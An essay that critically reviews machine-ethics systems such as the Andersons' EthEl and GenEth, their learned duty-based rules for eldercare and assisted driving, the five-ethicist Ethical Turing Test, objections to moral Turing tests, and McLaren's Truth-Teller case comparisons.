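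An ethicist who agreed that the robot should give the reminder would support at most those two rankings. Her answer would not show how to weigh harm against autonomy, the central conflict in EthEl, because every action scores 0 on harm at this moment. She might also question the coding, because reminding a patient to take medication scores −1 on good to the patient, the same as charging the battery. The robot therefore gives the reminder because it has a commitment, not because the pill will help.

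A full review would take much more work than checking MedEthEx's 18 cases. If each of the ten perceptions is either present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, though some are impossible, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged. Each possible combination needs its own 42 scores, one for each action on each duty. Reviewers could sample the combinations, focusing on those in which the robot warns or notifies, but they would also have to check whether the robot perceives the situation correctly.

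### How the team evaluated its approach

The team validated its principles with the Ethical Turing Test, in which five ethicists, including the project ethicist, answered written multiple-choice questions about medication reminders and three other kinds of dilemma. The ethicists did not judge how the Nao robot behaved with a patient, and the test could not show whether the robot's sensors had mistaken a sleeping resident for one ignoring a warning.

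In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe the approach in both a simulated and a real robot. They expect ethicists to reach a consensus in many areas where autonomous systems are likely to work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another. If so, judgements about machines may differ from judgements about people, so ethicists would need to judge the robot's own cases rather than assume that a rule for doctors also suits it.

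In Scientific American, the Andersons write that machines should not make autonomous decisions in situations where ethicists disagree. EthEl's first principle came from the treatment-refusal dilemma, the most contested one in their later test. By their own standard, then, that principle needed a separate check before a robot acted on it.

### Misselhorn's objection

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn regards the Andersons' work as the most detailed and promising attempt to give an eldercare system moral capacities, but thinks their method does not suit geriatric care. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), she first objects to relying on ethicists. She argues that it is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics, and that people in a liberal democracy have the right to choose their own conception of a good life. Moral decisions therefore have to be justified to the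 people they affect, who here are those in need of care, their relatives and their caregivers. Asking these people is the most direct way to learn what matters to them.

She recognises that some old people feel useless and believe they do not deserve certain treatments, so their stated preferences may reflect how others have treated them. She proposes discussing such views with them in interviews or focus groups, where ethicists can take part, instead of letting experts decide for them.

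Misselhorn also finds the three duties too coarse. They do not separate physical health from mental well-being, and they leave out dignity, self-respect, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data a robot collects. Finally, she objects that the learned rule is the same for everyone. Someone who fears a fall may want the robot to check on her when she has not moved for some time, while someone who values independence may find this annoying.

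Misselhorn proposes a system that would start with a set of values relevant to care and learn how its user ranks them. Researchers would first interview older people to identify the values, then write scenarios in which those values conflict. The user would choose between options in the scenarios, and the system would build a profile from the answers and keep adjusting it. She presents this as a plan for a system that nobody had yet built.

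The Andersons have a good reply to the charge of coarseness, because their method lets them add a duty whenever ethicists judge two dilemmas with identical scores differently. The Nao robot has seven duties where EthEl had three. If ethicists objected to a reminder in front of visitors but not to the same reminder in private, the difference would show that the coding had missed something, perhaps privacy or dignity. But someone first has to think of including visitors in a dilemma, and a resident who has been embarrassed in this way is more likely to do so than an ethicist. None of the four duties that the team added covers privacy or dignity.

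The best reply to Misselhorn's other objections is that the two systems are meant for different settings. She designed hers for one person at home who is physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions, and she excludes care residences. The Andersons' scenarios take place in an assisted-living facility. In one, two residents want the television remote at the same time, and the robot gives it to the one who did not get to watch her programme the day before. One resident's profile cannot settle such a dispute, so a shared robot needs a common rule. Residents could still help write that rule. The seven duties do not yet include fairness between residents.

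This reply does not justify the medication rule, because a reminder mainly concerns one person. Under the reminder system's first clause, the autonomy score makes no difference once the preventable harm is large enough. A resident could tell the staff that she would rather bear some pain than have a robot report her, and the robot would still report her. Misselhorn is right on this point, and adding more ethicists to the review would not solve the problem unless they changed the rule to account for what the resident wants.

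### What older people and carers might add

*What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* reports on focus groups that Draper, Sorell and colleagues held with older people in France, the Netherlands and the UK about the ethical principles that should guide social robots. In interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland, some participants appreciated the safety and reassurance that care technologies can offer, while others found alerts a burden and interventions unnecessary. The researchers suggested that dissatisfaction with professional care may arise when the carer and the older person hold different values. EthEl's coding cannot represent this difference, because the doctor enters the expected harm and benefit with no input from the patient.

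Carers may also need help interpreting how a patient responds to reminders. Lai and Mihailidis (2026) write in *Remindful* that reminder systems in dementia care typically send one-way prompts and do not help caregivers interpret how a person engages with them over time. They drew on what caregivers told them to develop a reminder platform to provide this help. EthEl has the same limitation, because its notification reports that a patient has not taken a medication but not whether this is unusual for her. A daughter who sees that her mother has begun to ignore only the evening reminders could look for a reason, such as tiredness, before treating each missed pill as a refusal.

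Other people's intentions can matter too. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* discusses a care robot called Sava, which might have to distinguish an intruder from a concerned neighbour who heard a fall. The article suggests a model that weighs a person's character, the quality of the action and its likely consequences to determine what is obligatory, permissible or prohibited. Nao's seven duties concern the patient and the robot's own work, so an open door would score the same for either visitor unless the robot's designers coded who was there and why.

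## GenEth and how an ethicist corrects it during training

In MedEthEx, the team chose the duties and the range of scores before entering any cases, so an ethicist could only fill in numbers. Anderson and Anderson later acknowledged that this had biased the learning towards the duties they had assumed. Their 2011 chapter, *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, proposed instead that the program learn features, duties and principles through a dialogue with ethicists. GenEth implements this plan, starting with no duties and adding them as an ethicist describes cases.

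### How the dialogue works

In GenEth, a feature is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or benefit, and GenEth uses an integer to represent how far it is present or absent. Each feature has a corresponding duty to minimise or maximise it. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if the better action has it or the worse action lacks it, and a duty to minimise it in the opposite case. The rest of the representation resembles MedEthEx's.

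The ethicist confirms or rejects each duty GenEth infers. In a 2013 example, Anderson and Anderson describe a patient who does not want a pill that would make him slightly more comfortable. The user judged that the robot should not notify the overseer and named benefit as the relevant feature. Because not notifying lacked the benefit, GenEth inferred a duty to minimise benefit. The user rejected this, so the program switched to a duty to maximise benefit.

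After that correction, the preferred action was worse on benefit and no better on anything else, but GenEth requires a preferable action to do better on at least one duty. The program prompted the user for another feature, and the user supplied respect for autonomy. It then prompted the user to reconsider an earlier case, which turned out to involve autonomy too.

### The first two driving cases

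The main example in the 2014 article is a car that can take over from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. In the first case, an object is ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. In the second, the driver keeps weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead.

| Case and action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take control | +1 | −1 | −1 |
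| 1. Do not take control | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2. Take control | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2. Do not take control | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The ethicist enters the first case and judges that the car should not take control. She names the three features, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise each. The positive case has differentials of 0, 0 and +2, and the negative case has 0, 0 and −2. The scores run from −1 to +1, so the lowest possible differential is −2, and GenEth begins with that minimum for every duty. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough to exclude the negative case. The rule so far is that an action is preferable if its autonomy differential is at least −1.

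In the second case, the ethicist wants the car to take control. The positive case is 0, +2 and −2, and the negative case is 0, −2 and +2. The first rule gives the wrong answer here, because it favours whichever action respects the driver's autonomy. GenEth goes back to minimums of −2 and raises them again. Once the first clause excludes both negative cases, it no longer covers the second positive case, so the program adds another clause for it. An action is now preferable if it meets either of these conditions:

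- staying in lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1
- staying in lane at least +1

In a third case, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist leaves the driver in control. The case adds two more features, with corresponding duties to keep within the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. The rule does not change, because its existing clauses already give the right answer.

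### When two cases contradict each other

GenEth compares each new case with the earlier ones. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, it prompts the user to change a verdict or find a difference that the coding missed. If both verdicts are correct, there must be such a difference. One case may have a feature that the other lacks, or the same feature to a greater degree.

The medication example contains one contradiction of each kind. After the case of the slightly more comfortable patient, the user entered a case in which the pill would eliminate debilitating symptoms, and judged that the robot should notify the overseer. Benefit was scored only from −1 to +1, so the two cases had identical scores. The user widened the range to ±2, which gave the cases different scores, and GenEth produced the three-clause reminder rule described earlier.

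In the next case, the patient did not respond to the reminder at all. The benefit at stake was small, as in the first refusal, but this time the user wanted the robot to notify. The user resolved the contradiction by adding interaction as a feature.

The check shows that something is missing, but not what. An ethicist could instead have removed the contradiction by changing the autonomy scores, on the grounds that a silent patient has expressed no wish for the robot to respect. The choice affects the rule. The clause that GenEth learned for interaction sets no minimum for any other duty, so if a patient has dozed off, the robot reports the silence however unimportant the pill is.

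GenEth also looks for contradictions. It prompts the user for cases in which the other action is preferable, cases that clash with earlier ones, and cases involving duties or combinations of duties that no clause mentions yet. This is an advantage over waiting for a reviewer to object, but the user still has to think of the cases.

### What the check misses

An ethicist can make a mistake that never produces a contradiction. In the fourth driving case, the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. Leaving the driver in control scores −2 on preventing harm. In the sixth case, the car is about to hit a person and the driver has not begun to brake, yet leaving the driver in control scores only −1. It is hard to see why running someone over should count as the lesser failure. The verdict in both cases is to take control, so GenEth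 finds no contradiction, and an outside ethicist would have to notice the mistake by comparing the scores.

GenEth also cannot add a feature that nobody mentions. None of the driving duties concerns whether the driver is fit to drive, so a drunk driver who moves into a clear lane to avoid an object would receive the same scores as the driver in the first case, and the car would leave him in control. Unless an ethicist enters this case, the rule remains complete and consistent. If she entered it and chose the opposite action, GenEth would detect the contradiction and prompt her to say how the two cases differ.

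The dialogue would not reveal another kind of error, in which the car can confuse cases that the ethicist tells apart. In the hospital case, the evidence of an emergency is the car's GPS destination, but a nurse who is late for her shift at the hospital would have the same destination. An ethicist who knew why she was going there would score her case differently from the passenger's, so GenEth would find no contradiction, even though the car might not be able to distinguish the two cases.

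### Five clauses for a car

In the remaining training case, a driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the ethicist says the car should take control. Anderson and Anderson report the following principle, drawn from all six cases.

| Clause | Minimum differentials | Training cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staying in lane 1 | 2 (weaving) |
| 2 | Preventing collision 1 | 4 (hay bale) |
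| 3 | Preventing harm 1 | 3 (hospital), 4 (hay bale), 6 (person ahead) |
| 4 | Speed limit 1, preventing harm −1 | 5 (speeding) |
| 5 | Staying in lane −1, autonomy −1, speed limit −1, preventing harm −1 | 1 (clear lane) |

The article's commentary swaps clauses 4 and 5 when it matches them to the cases, an error a reviewer could catch by doing the subtraction. The Andersons summarise the principle in English, in terms most ethicists could probably endorse: staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

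Now suppose that a driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would return the car to the lane. The Andersons do not discuss this case. Scored in the same way as their own, it looks like this:

| Duty | Take control | Do not take control | Duty differential (take minus do not take) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in lane | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Driver autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
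| Speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preventing harm | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Taking control satisfies clause 1, which requires only a lane differential of at least 1. When the two actions are compared in the opposite order, the harm differential is +2, so not taking control satisfies clause 3. The principle therefore makes each action preferable to the other. Scoring the harm more severely doesn't change this, because clause 1 has no harm requirement.

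The team's later work explains what a machine would do with this result. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) specifies that when different clauses favour different actions, neither action is preferable and there is "no ethical justification to choose one over the other". *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) lets a system choose freely among the highest-ranked actions. Under these rules, the car could steer back towards the pedestrian. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson suggests choosing either action when time runs out and the duties are closely tied. That is reasonable for a near tie, but the tie here exists only because clause 1 lacks a minimum for harm.

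An ethicist could repair the rule by entering the pedestrian as a seventh case. Clause 1 would then cover a negative case, and adding a minimum of −1 for harm would exclude it but keep the case of the weaving driver. Clause 2 has the same weakness, since it favours preventing a collision even if the car has to swerve towards someone. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle from so few cases does not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and that more cases would probably refine it. A program could list every combination of differentials for which the rule favours both actions, so that the ethicist can judge those first.

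Such a search would not find every bad generalisation. If a driver is slightly over the speed limit, taking control scores +1 and not taking it scores −1, so the speed differential is +2. This satisfies clause 4, so the car takes control, and no clause favours leaving the driver alone. The ethicist had approved taking control only for a driver greatly exceeding the limit. The rule gives a single, consistent answer, and only a person judging the case can say whether it is too intrusive.

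### When ethicists disagree

Anderson and Anderson claim that GenEth shows precisely what a disagreement between ethicists is about. Suppose one ethicist would take control from the weaving driver and a second would leave him in control. If the second thinks a sudden takeover might startle him into a crash, she has identified a different feature. If she accepts the three features but thinks taking control violates his autonomy more seriously than the first ethicist does, they disagree about degree. If their scores are identical and they still choose different actions, they must give the duties different weights.

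GenEth would treat this last disagreement as a contradiction and prompt for a new feature, a wider range or a different verdict. These options suit one ethicist who has judged two cases, because if she is right about both, the cases must differ in some way. But when two ethicists disagree about the same case, there may be no missing feature, because one of them may simply care more about autonomy. Pressing them for another feature could make a dispute about values look like a dispute about coding, and changing the verdict would require one of them to give way. GenEth can help locate such a disagreement, but it has no method for resolving it.

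Neither of the two GenEth papers reports ethicists working through a disagreement in this way. The contradictions in the medication example arose between cases that one user had entered, and the driving example involves a single ethicist. The Ethical Turing Test recorded where ethicists disagreed with the system's choices, but not whether they disagreed because of features, degrees or weights. The team's usual procedure also makes such a demonstration unlikely. According to its website, Machine Ethics, the first step is to find cases on which there is general agreement, so contested cases tend not to reach GenEth.

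The Andersons' policy is that machines should not decide cases on which ethicists do not agree. In 2014 they applied it where there is "genuine disagreement" among ethicists, and in 2015 where there is "no consensus at present". The 2015 version is stricter because it also stops machines from deciding questions that ethicists have not yet discussed.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that a machine may be forced to choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice. In the driving dilemma, for example, "do not take control" is one of the two actions, so a car that abstains has still chosen one. The Andersons could reply that the policy is for designers, who should keep machines out of contested domains, but a contested case can arise after the car is on the road, even in a domain where most cases are easy.

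In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson says that she and Michael Anderson had until recently opposed autonomous machines wherever life-and-death decisions arise, partly because even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the factors. She now thinks that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that adopting the majority's view on what the cars should do in fatal situations might persuade the public to accept them. She considers this consistent with leaving life-and-death decisions to humans, because humans give the cars their rules. But by the same reasoning, humans would be making the decisions of a machine that followed any principle GenEth learns, even one on which ethicists are divided, because humans supply the verdicts behind it.

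Awad and colleagues propose asking members of the public to judge short scenarios, then using ILP to extract a rule from their answers. They doubt that a few experts should settle contested trade-offs alone, and note that a German committee on automated vehicles, formed in 2016, was inconclusive on such questions. Public judgments give the program a verdict where ethicists cannot agree, but a training case records only which action won, so a narrow majority looks the same as a unanimous one. Anderson and Anderson had suggested a partial remedy in 2014, attaching a degree of certainty to each clause, based perhaps on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A reviewer could then see which clauses depended on a close vote.

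## GenEth's test with five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to derive principles for four kinds of dilemma: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. To check the results, they gave five ethicists, including the project ethicist, a written multiple-choice test that they call an Ethical Turing Test. The ethicists chose the same action as the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The test is the Andersons' main evidence that ethicists outside the team accept their systems' decisions.

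### The questions

Each question describes a situation where the system must choose between two actions, and the ethicist picks the one she thinks is ethically preferable. The system passes if a "significant number" of answers match, but the Andersons do not say how many that is. They call 88% a promising result, but in their abstract they go further and describe the principles as verified.

The test had 28 questions in total. The 2014 text says there were 28 in each of the four domains, but that would make 112 questions and 560 answers from the five ethicists, not 140. The individual scores also fit only a total of 28. An ethicist who disagreed three times would agree on 89% of 28 questions, as the Andersons report, but on 97% of 112. The team later reported the correct total. The 2014 text also labels two people "Ethicist 3" and never mentions an Ethicist 5, so the last two labels should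 presumably be 4 and 5. When Anderson and Anderson reprinted the results in 2015, they changed "140 questions" to "140 responses" but kept the other two errors.

Seventeen of the questions were training cases: four on medication, four on treatment, three on search and rescue and six on driving. The other 11 were held-out cases. Both held-out driving questions are close to training cases. In one, the driver is slightly over the speed limit, while the driver in the training case is far over it. In the other, a driver who is alone starts to brake for a bale of hay, as in another training case, but no vehicle is close behind.

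### Recounting the answers

The project ethicist agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The four outside ethicists agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21, for a total of 95 of 112 answers (85%). Leaving out the project ethicist lowers the overall rate by only three percentage points. Her answers matter more to the Andersons' claim that the ethicists reached a consensus on all 28 questions, which they base on reporting that all five agreed with the system on 17 and a majority did on the other 11.

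The 17 dissenting answers were spread across those 11 dilemmas, with at most two on each, so six dilemmas must have had two dissents and five must have had one. The project ethicist never dissented, which means all 17 came from outside ethicists.

| Number of dilemmas | All five ethicists (for / against the system's choice) | Four outside ethicists (for / against) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
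| 5 | 4 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| 6 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

On six dilemmas, the outside ethicists split evenly, and the project ethicist's answer gave the system its majority. Without her, the system had majority support on 22 of the 28 dilemmas, or 79%. The ties do not show that the system was wrong, since half of the outside ethicists agreed with it. But a three-to-two vote is not what people usually mean by consensus. These six dilemmas look like candidates for the Andersons' policy of keeping machines out of contested decisions.

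Certain questions seem to have divided the ethicists, either because the dilemma was hard or because the wording was unclear, though the numbers are too small to prove much. One unusual ethicist cannot explain all the disagreement, because the ethicist with the lowest score dissented on seven dilemmas and the dissents on the other four contested dilemmas came from other people. Carelessness is not a very good explanation either, because six dilemmas had two or more dissents. If the four outside ethicists had each dissented the same number of times but on random questions, about three dilemmas would have had that many.

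Agreement of 85% is well above the 50% that random choices would produce. It is also higher than some crude rules would achieve. For example, a program that always took control of the car would match the project's own verdicts in four of the six driving training cases.

The four outside ethicists agreed with the system more often than with one another. On average, two of them chose the same action 77% of the time. Four people form six pairs, which gives 168 comparisons across the 28 dilemmas. In five dilemmas there was one dissenter, so three pairs disagreed, and in six there was a tie, so four pairs disagreed. That makes 39 disagreements (5 × 3 + 6 × 4).

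The Andersons do not report this comparison, although it is good evidence for their system. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because anyone who sides with a group's majority whenever there is one will tend to agree with its members more than they agree with each other. Still, the system did side with the outside ethicists' majority whenever they had one, and so did the project ethicist, who gave the same 28 answers. The test therefore shows how typical her views were as much as how well the program learned.

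### Training cases and held-out cases

GenEth's principles always reproduce the verdicts in their training cases. When an outside ethicist dissents on a training case, she is disagreeing with a verdict that the team entered, not with anything that the program inferred. The answers therefore test different things:

| | 17 training cases | 11 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Project ethicist | 17 answers: does she stand by the verdicts used in training? | 11 answers: did the program generalise as she would? |
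| Four outside ethicists | 68 answers: do others accept the training verdicts? | 44 answers: do others accept the program's generalisations? |

The 68 answers in the lower left are useful because they test the consensus that the Andersons' method assumes. But only 44 of the 140 answers, or 31%, come from outside ethicists judging cases that were not used to train the program.

The Andersons plot every answer in a chart, but they do not state in the text how the dissents divided between training and held-out cases. Judging from the totals alone, the outside ethicists could have agreed with the system on as few as 27 of the 44 held-out answers (61%), if all 17 dissents fell there, or on all 44, if none did. The 88% therefore cannot be read as the system's success rate on new cases.

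The Andersons find it reassuring that the project ethicist agreed with the system on every held-out case. The comparison is a fair test of whether the program extended the training verdicts as she would have, if she answered from the case descriptions and did not apply the principle she already knew. Her agreement gives little reason for anyone else to accept the results.

The question about slight speeding was worth including because, under the scoring used earlier, the learned principle takes control from this driver too. No dilemma had a majority against the system, so at least three of the five ethicists accepted its answer to this one. One of the five was the project ethicist, so only two outside ethicists are certain to have supported this fairly intrusive policy.

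### What the ethicists saw

The test compared the ethicists' choices with the system's, and the Andersons do not report showing the ethicists any of the principles. It therefore measures agreement with the system's choices, not endorsement of its principles. The test did not reveal a serious fault in the driving principle, whose clause about staying in lane lacks a minimum for harm and could let the car steer back towards a pedestrian. If the two held-out cases are scored like the training cases they resemble, adding that minimum would not change the answer to any of the eight driving questions, so the faulty and repaired principles would get the same score. A stored list of 28 answers with no principle behind it would also get that score.

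The clause makes taking control preferable whenever this keeps the car in its lane better, even if someone is standing in the lane. An ethicist who read the clause might have noticed this problem quickly.

The test also didn't record why an ethicist chose one action over the other. For example, an ethicist who thinks that a car should never overrule its driver would leave the driver in control on the way to hospital. Her answer would count as a match with the learned principle, even though she rejects much of it. Asking for reasons on the form would have revealed such disagreement.

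The Andersons do not report going back to the dissenting ethicists or changing a principle because of their answers, and their 2015 paper prints the same five driving clauses. The six ties would have been useful input for GenEth. Entering a dissenting verdict on a training case would have triggered the program's check for contradictions, which might have shown whether the disagreement could be about the coding of the case.

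### Disagreement about refused treatment

Treatment reconsideration was the most contested of the four domains. If this means that it had the most dissents, it had at least five of the 17, spread over at least three questions. The MedEthEx team had assumed a consensus on this dilemma.

Anderson and Anderson believe that agreement would rise across the test if they reworded the questions to "more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". They are probably right, and in some cases this would be an improvement. When a question says that a driver is slightly over the speed limit, one ethicist may imagine an empty motorway and another a street beside a school. Specifying the road would remove a disagreement that has nothing to do with ethics.

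But rewording a question can also give the ethicist the team's scoring of the case. For example, a question about MedEthEx's virus patient could add that his decision is not fully autonomous and that only mild discomfort is at stake. More ethicists might then choose the system's answer, but they would no longer be judging for themselves how autonomous the decision was or how much the discomfort mattered. Their answers would test how the principle weighs the duties, but not whether the team had scored the case well.

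Rewording the questions would also make it harder to tell whether the system had improved. The Andersons argue that more matches on their test can be evidence of progress, but that works only if the questions stay the same. Otherwise, a higher score might come from clearer or more leading questions. The team could test whether the wording mattered by giving the old version to one group of new ethicists and the new version to another, then asking both groups which features they had considered.

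The Andersons also point out that autonomous systems are less likely to work in the treatment domain because it is ethically sensitive. This is a reasonable point about MedEthEx, which only gives advice. But it is not a defense of the principle, which they had already reused in EthEl.

The contrast with the other domains is also doubtful. The Andersons suggest that search and rescue and assisted driving might be less ethically sensitive, but one of their driving questions is about a car that will soon hit a person. The treatment dilemma stands out instead because it concerns how far someone may press a competent adult about a decision that is his to make. The medication domain raises a milder form of the same question when a robot decides whether to report a patient. If the medication questions had included a patient who understood the consequences and refused on religious grounds, the ethicists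 might have disagreed there too.

### From Turing's test to an ethical one

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to avoid disputes about what intelligence is. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), which the Andersons credit as the inspiration for their own test.

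In the simplest moral Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine about morality. Allen and his colleagues saw that this puts too much weight on being able to explain one's reasons. They considered giving the judge anonymous descriptions of their actions instead. But a machine could then fail because it behaved noticeably better than the person, so they considered a comparative test, in which the judge says which of the two behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it significantly more often than the person. They recognised that even this standard might be too low, because people often behave badly and we may want machines to do better.

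The Andersons dropped Turing's guessing game, so nobody in their test tries to tell a machine from a person. They also set the standard by what ethicists think is right instead of what ordinary people do. They say that this holds the principle to "the highest standards", and it does answer the worry about copying bad behaviour. But Turing hoped to avoid disputes about intelligence by using a judge who does not need to know what intelligence is, and the Andersons' test cannot avoid disputes about ethics in that way. It needs right answers to compare with the system's, and the ethicists gave different answers on 11 of the 28 dilemmas.

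### Objections to moral Turing tests

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that a test of this kind is not enough to evaluate how an autonomous system behaves. They think imitation is a flawed basis for it, because a system might deceive the judge to pass, reason badly, or behave less well than it could. They prefer verification, in which designers make a system transparent and have it represent explicitly how its decisions follow from norms.

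The point about deception has little force against the Andersons' test, because GenEth applies a fixed rule and does not have to pass as human. The point about bad reasoning is much stronger, since a stored list of answers would have done equally well. The test also gives no credit for judging better than the ethicists. A system's score would fall if it took into account something important that most of them had missed. This fits poorly with Susan Anderson's view in the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, where she criticises AI researchers for trying to reproduce human values and says that "we can do better than model human behavior".

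The best reply to Arnold and Scheutz is that verification cannot replace judgements about cases. An engineer could verify that a car follows all five driving clauses exactly, even the one that might steer it back towards a pedestrian. Someone still has to decide whether the clauses are acceptable, and one good way is to look at what they imply in particular cases. GenEth also provides much of the transparency that Arnold and Scheutz want, because its principles are explicit and a reviewer can trace each clause to the training cases behind it. The Andersons' test did not use that transparency. The ethicists could have judged the cases first, so that the principle did not influence them, and then read the clauses and looked for situations in which the clauses would go wrong.

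Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that moral Turing tests examine how well an agent converses, even though morality is mainly about what agents do. The Andersons' test involved neither conversation with the system nor observation of its behaviour, because the ethicists judged choices on paper. A questionnaire can include dilemmas that nobody could responsibly stage, such as a car about to hit a person, but the ethicists' answers cannot show whether a real car would recognise the person in time.

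The wider debate has continued in the journal *Philosophy and Technology*. Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defended the idea. Later that year, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the moral test with Turing's own, and Bohn replied with *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025).

### Later tests

The Andersons' 2015 paper reports the same run as the 2014 paper, with the same totals and the same mislabelled ethicists. Their 2018 journal version of the GenEth paper, in *Paladyn*, again presents the test with five ethicists. Properly repeating the test would require new ethicists and, ideally, new cases that the team had not chosen. This would take little effort, since the original test needed only 28 answers from each person.

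Other researchers have run related tests on language models, but these tests do not check a learned principle. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked members of the public to compare moral evaluations by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4. According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, 286 US adults each read ten pairs of answers explaining why an action was right or wrong.

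When the participants tried to identify the computer's answers, they did significantly better than chance, so GPT-4 failed this part of the test. Aharoni and colleagues think it may have failed because its answers seemed better than the human ones. Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen this difficulty when they considered asking the judge to compare the human and the machine instead of guessing which was which. The study also raises the concern that people may accept harmful advice because it sounds good. This concern does not arise in the Andersons' test, because their ethicists compared two actions and the system did not argue for either of them.

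*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) is closer to the Andersons' test in using an ethicist as the standard. It compares GPT-4's advice with the advice that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave in "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example and then gave it dilemmas from the column. This design has two advantages over the Andersons' questionnaire. The dilemmas come from a newspaper column rather than from the team that built the system, and the expert's answer includes his analysis as well as his conclusion. But Appiah is the only expert, so if he and GPT-4 disagreed about a dilemma, the researchers could not tell from his answer alone whether other ethicists would also be divided over it, as the Andersons' outside ethicists were on six of the Andersons' dilemmas.

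## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO in truth-telling and engineering ethics

Two older systems also rely on judged cases, but neither learns a decision rule from them or chooses an action. Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, built Truth-Teller with Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s and later built SIROCCO. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about telling the truth and lists the reasons that apply to both, more strongly to one, or to only one. SIROCCO takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves the code provisions and past cases that may bear on it. Neither system gives verdicts that could be compared with those of ethicists, as in GenEth's test, so ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons instead, and the published opinions of an engineering board served as the standard for SIROCCO.

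### How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, draw on casuistry, the practice of resolving a moral problem by comparing it with other cases. They cite a procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong, in which a person identifies the relevant principles and duties, the possible actions, and the ways cases of this type can differ. For each action, she finds a paradigm case in which that action would be right, then works out which paradigm her own case most resembles. Truth-Teller produces the kind of comparison that the last step requires, but it does not carry out the procedure itself.

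One of their examples pairs a lawyer with a baseball coach. Victor, a young lawyer, has to decide whether to mention that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction his client needs. Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over age. He has to decide whether to ignore this.

The program works from a coded version of each story rather than its text. This version records the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The program then looks for corresponding reasons across the stories. Its hierarchy of reasons, based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, has four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams are entitled to a game played by the rules. Both reasons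 fall under fairness, so the program matches them.

It then labels each reason with qualifiers that make it stronger or weaker:

| Qualifier | Victor: disclose inexperience | Terry: uphold the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | High | Average |
| Duty | High | Average |
| Criticality (how serious the consequences are) | Average | Average |
| Rests on an ethical principle | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |

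McLaren and Ashley define one reason as stronger than another if it has higher criticality, or if it is stronger on at least one of the other four qualifiers and weaker on none of them. Victor's reason is therefore stronger. The definition avoids numerical weights, but it allows two reasons to each be stronger than the other. This happens when one has higher criticality, the other involves more trust, and they are otherwise equal. The MedEthEx clauses contain similar contradictions. The problem is less serious in Truth-Teller, which can present an argument for each side without choosing between them.

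Truth-Teller's output for Victor and Terry gives the trust between a lawyer and his client as its one argument that Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth. It gives four arguments for Terry: he would set children an example of honesty, the competitive advantage of keeping quiet is probably small, his reasons for honesty are all principled, and they are all altruistic.

The last two arguments both depend on the fact that honesty might also earn Victor goodwill that benefits him later. Without this selfish reason, he would match Terry on both points. So an extra reason to tell the truth makes his case for telling it look weaker. His motives may affect what we think of him, but they do not reduce his client's claim to the information.

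When the stakes in two cases are very different, the program does not produce an argument about which person has the stronger case. In another comparison, a man asks Josh where his neighbour Judy lives. Josh recognises him from the newspaper as a murderer who killed two of his three ex-wives, and Judy is the third. The output for Victor and Josh begins with the danger to Judy's life, describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare, and then lists Victor's less serious reasons. The program has five such types of comparison and selects one by how similar the reasons and consequences are.

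### How five ethicists graded the comparisons

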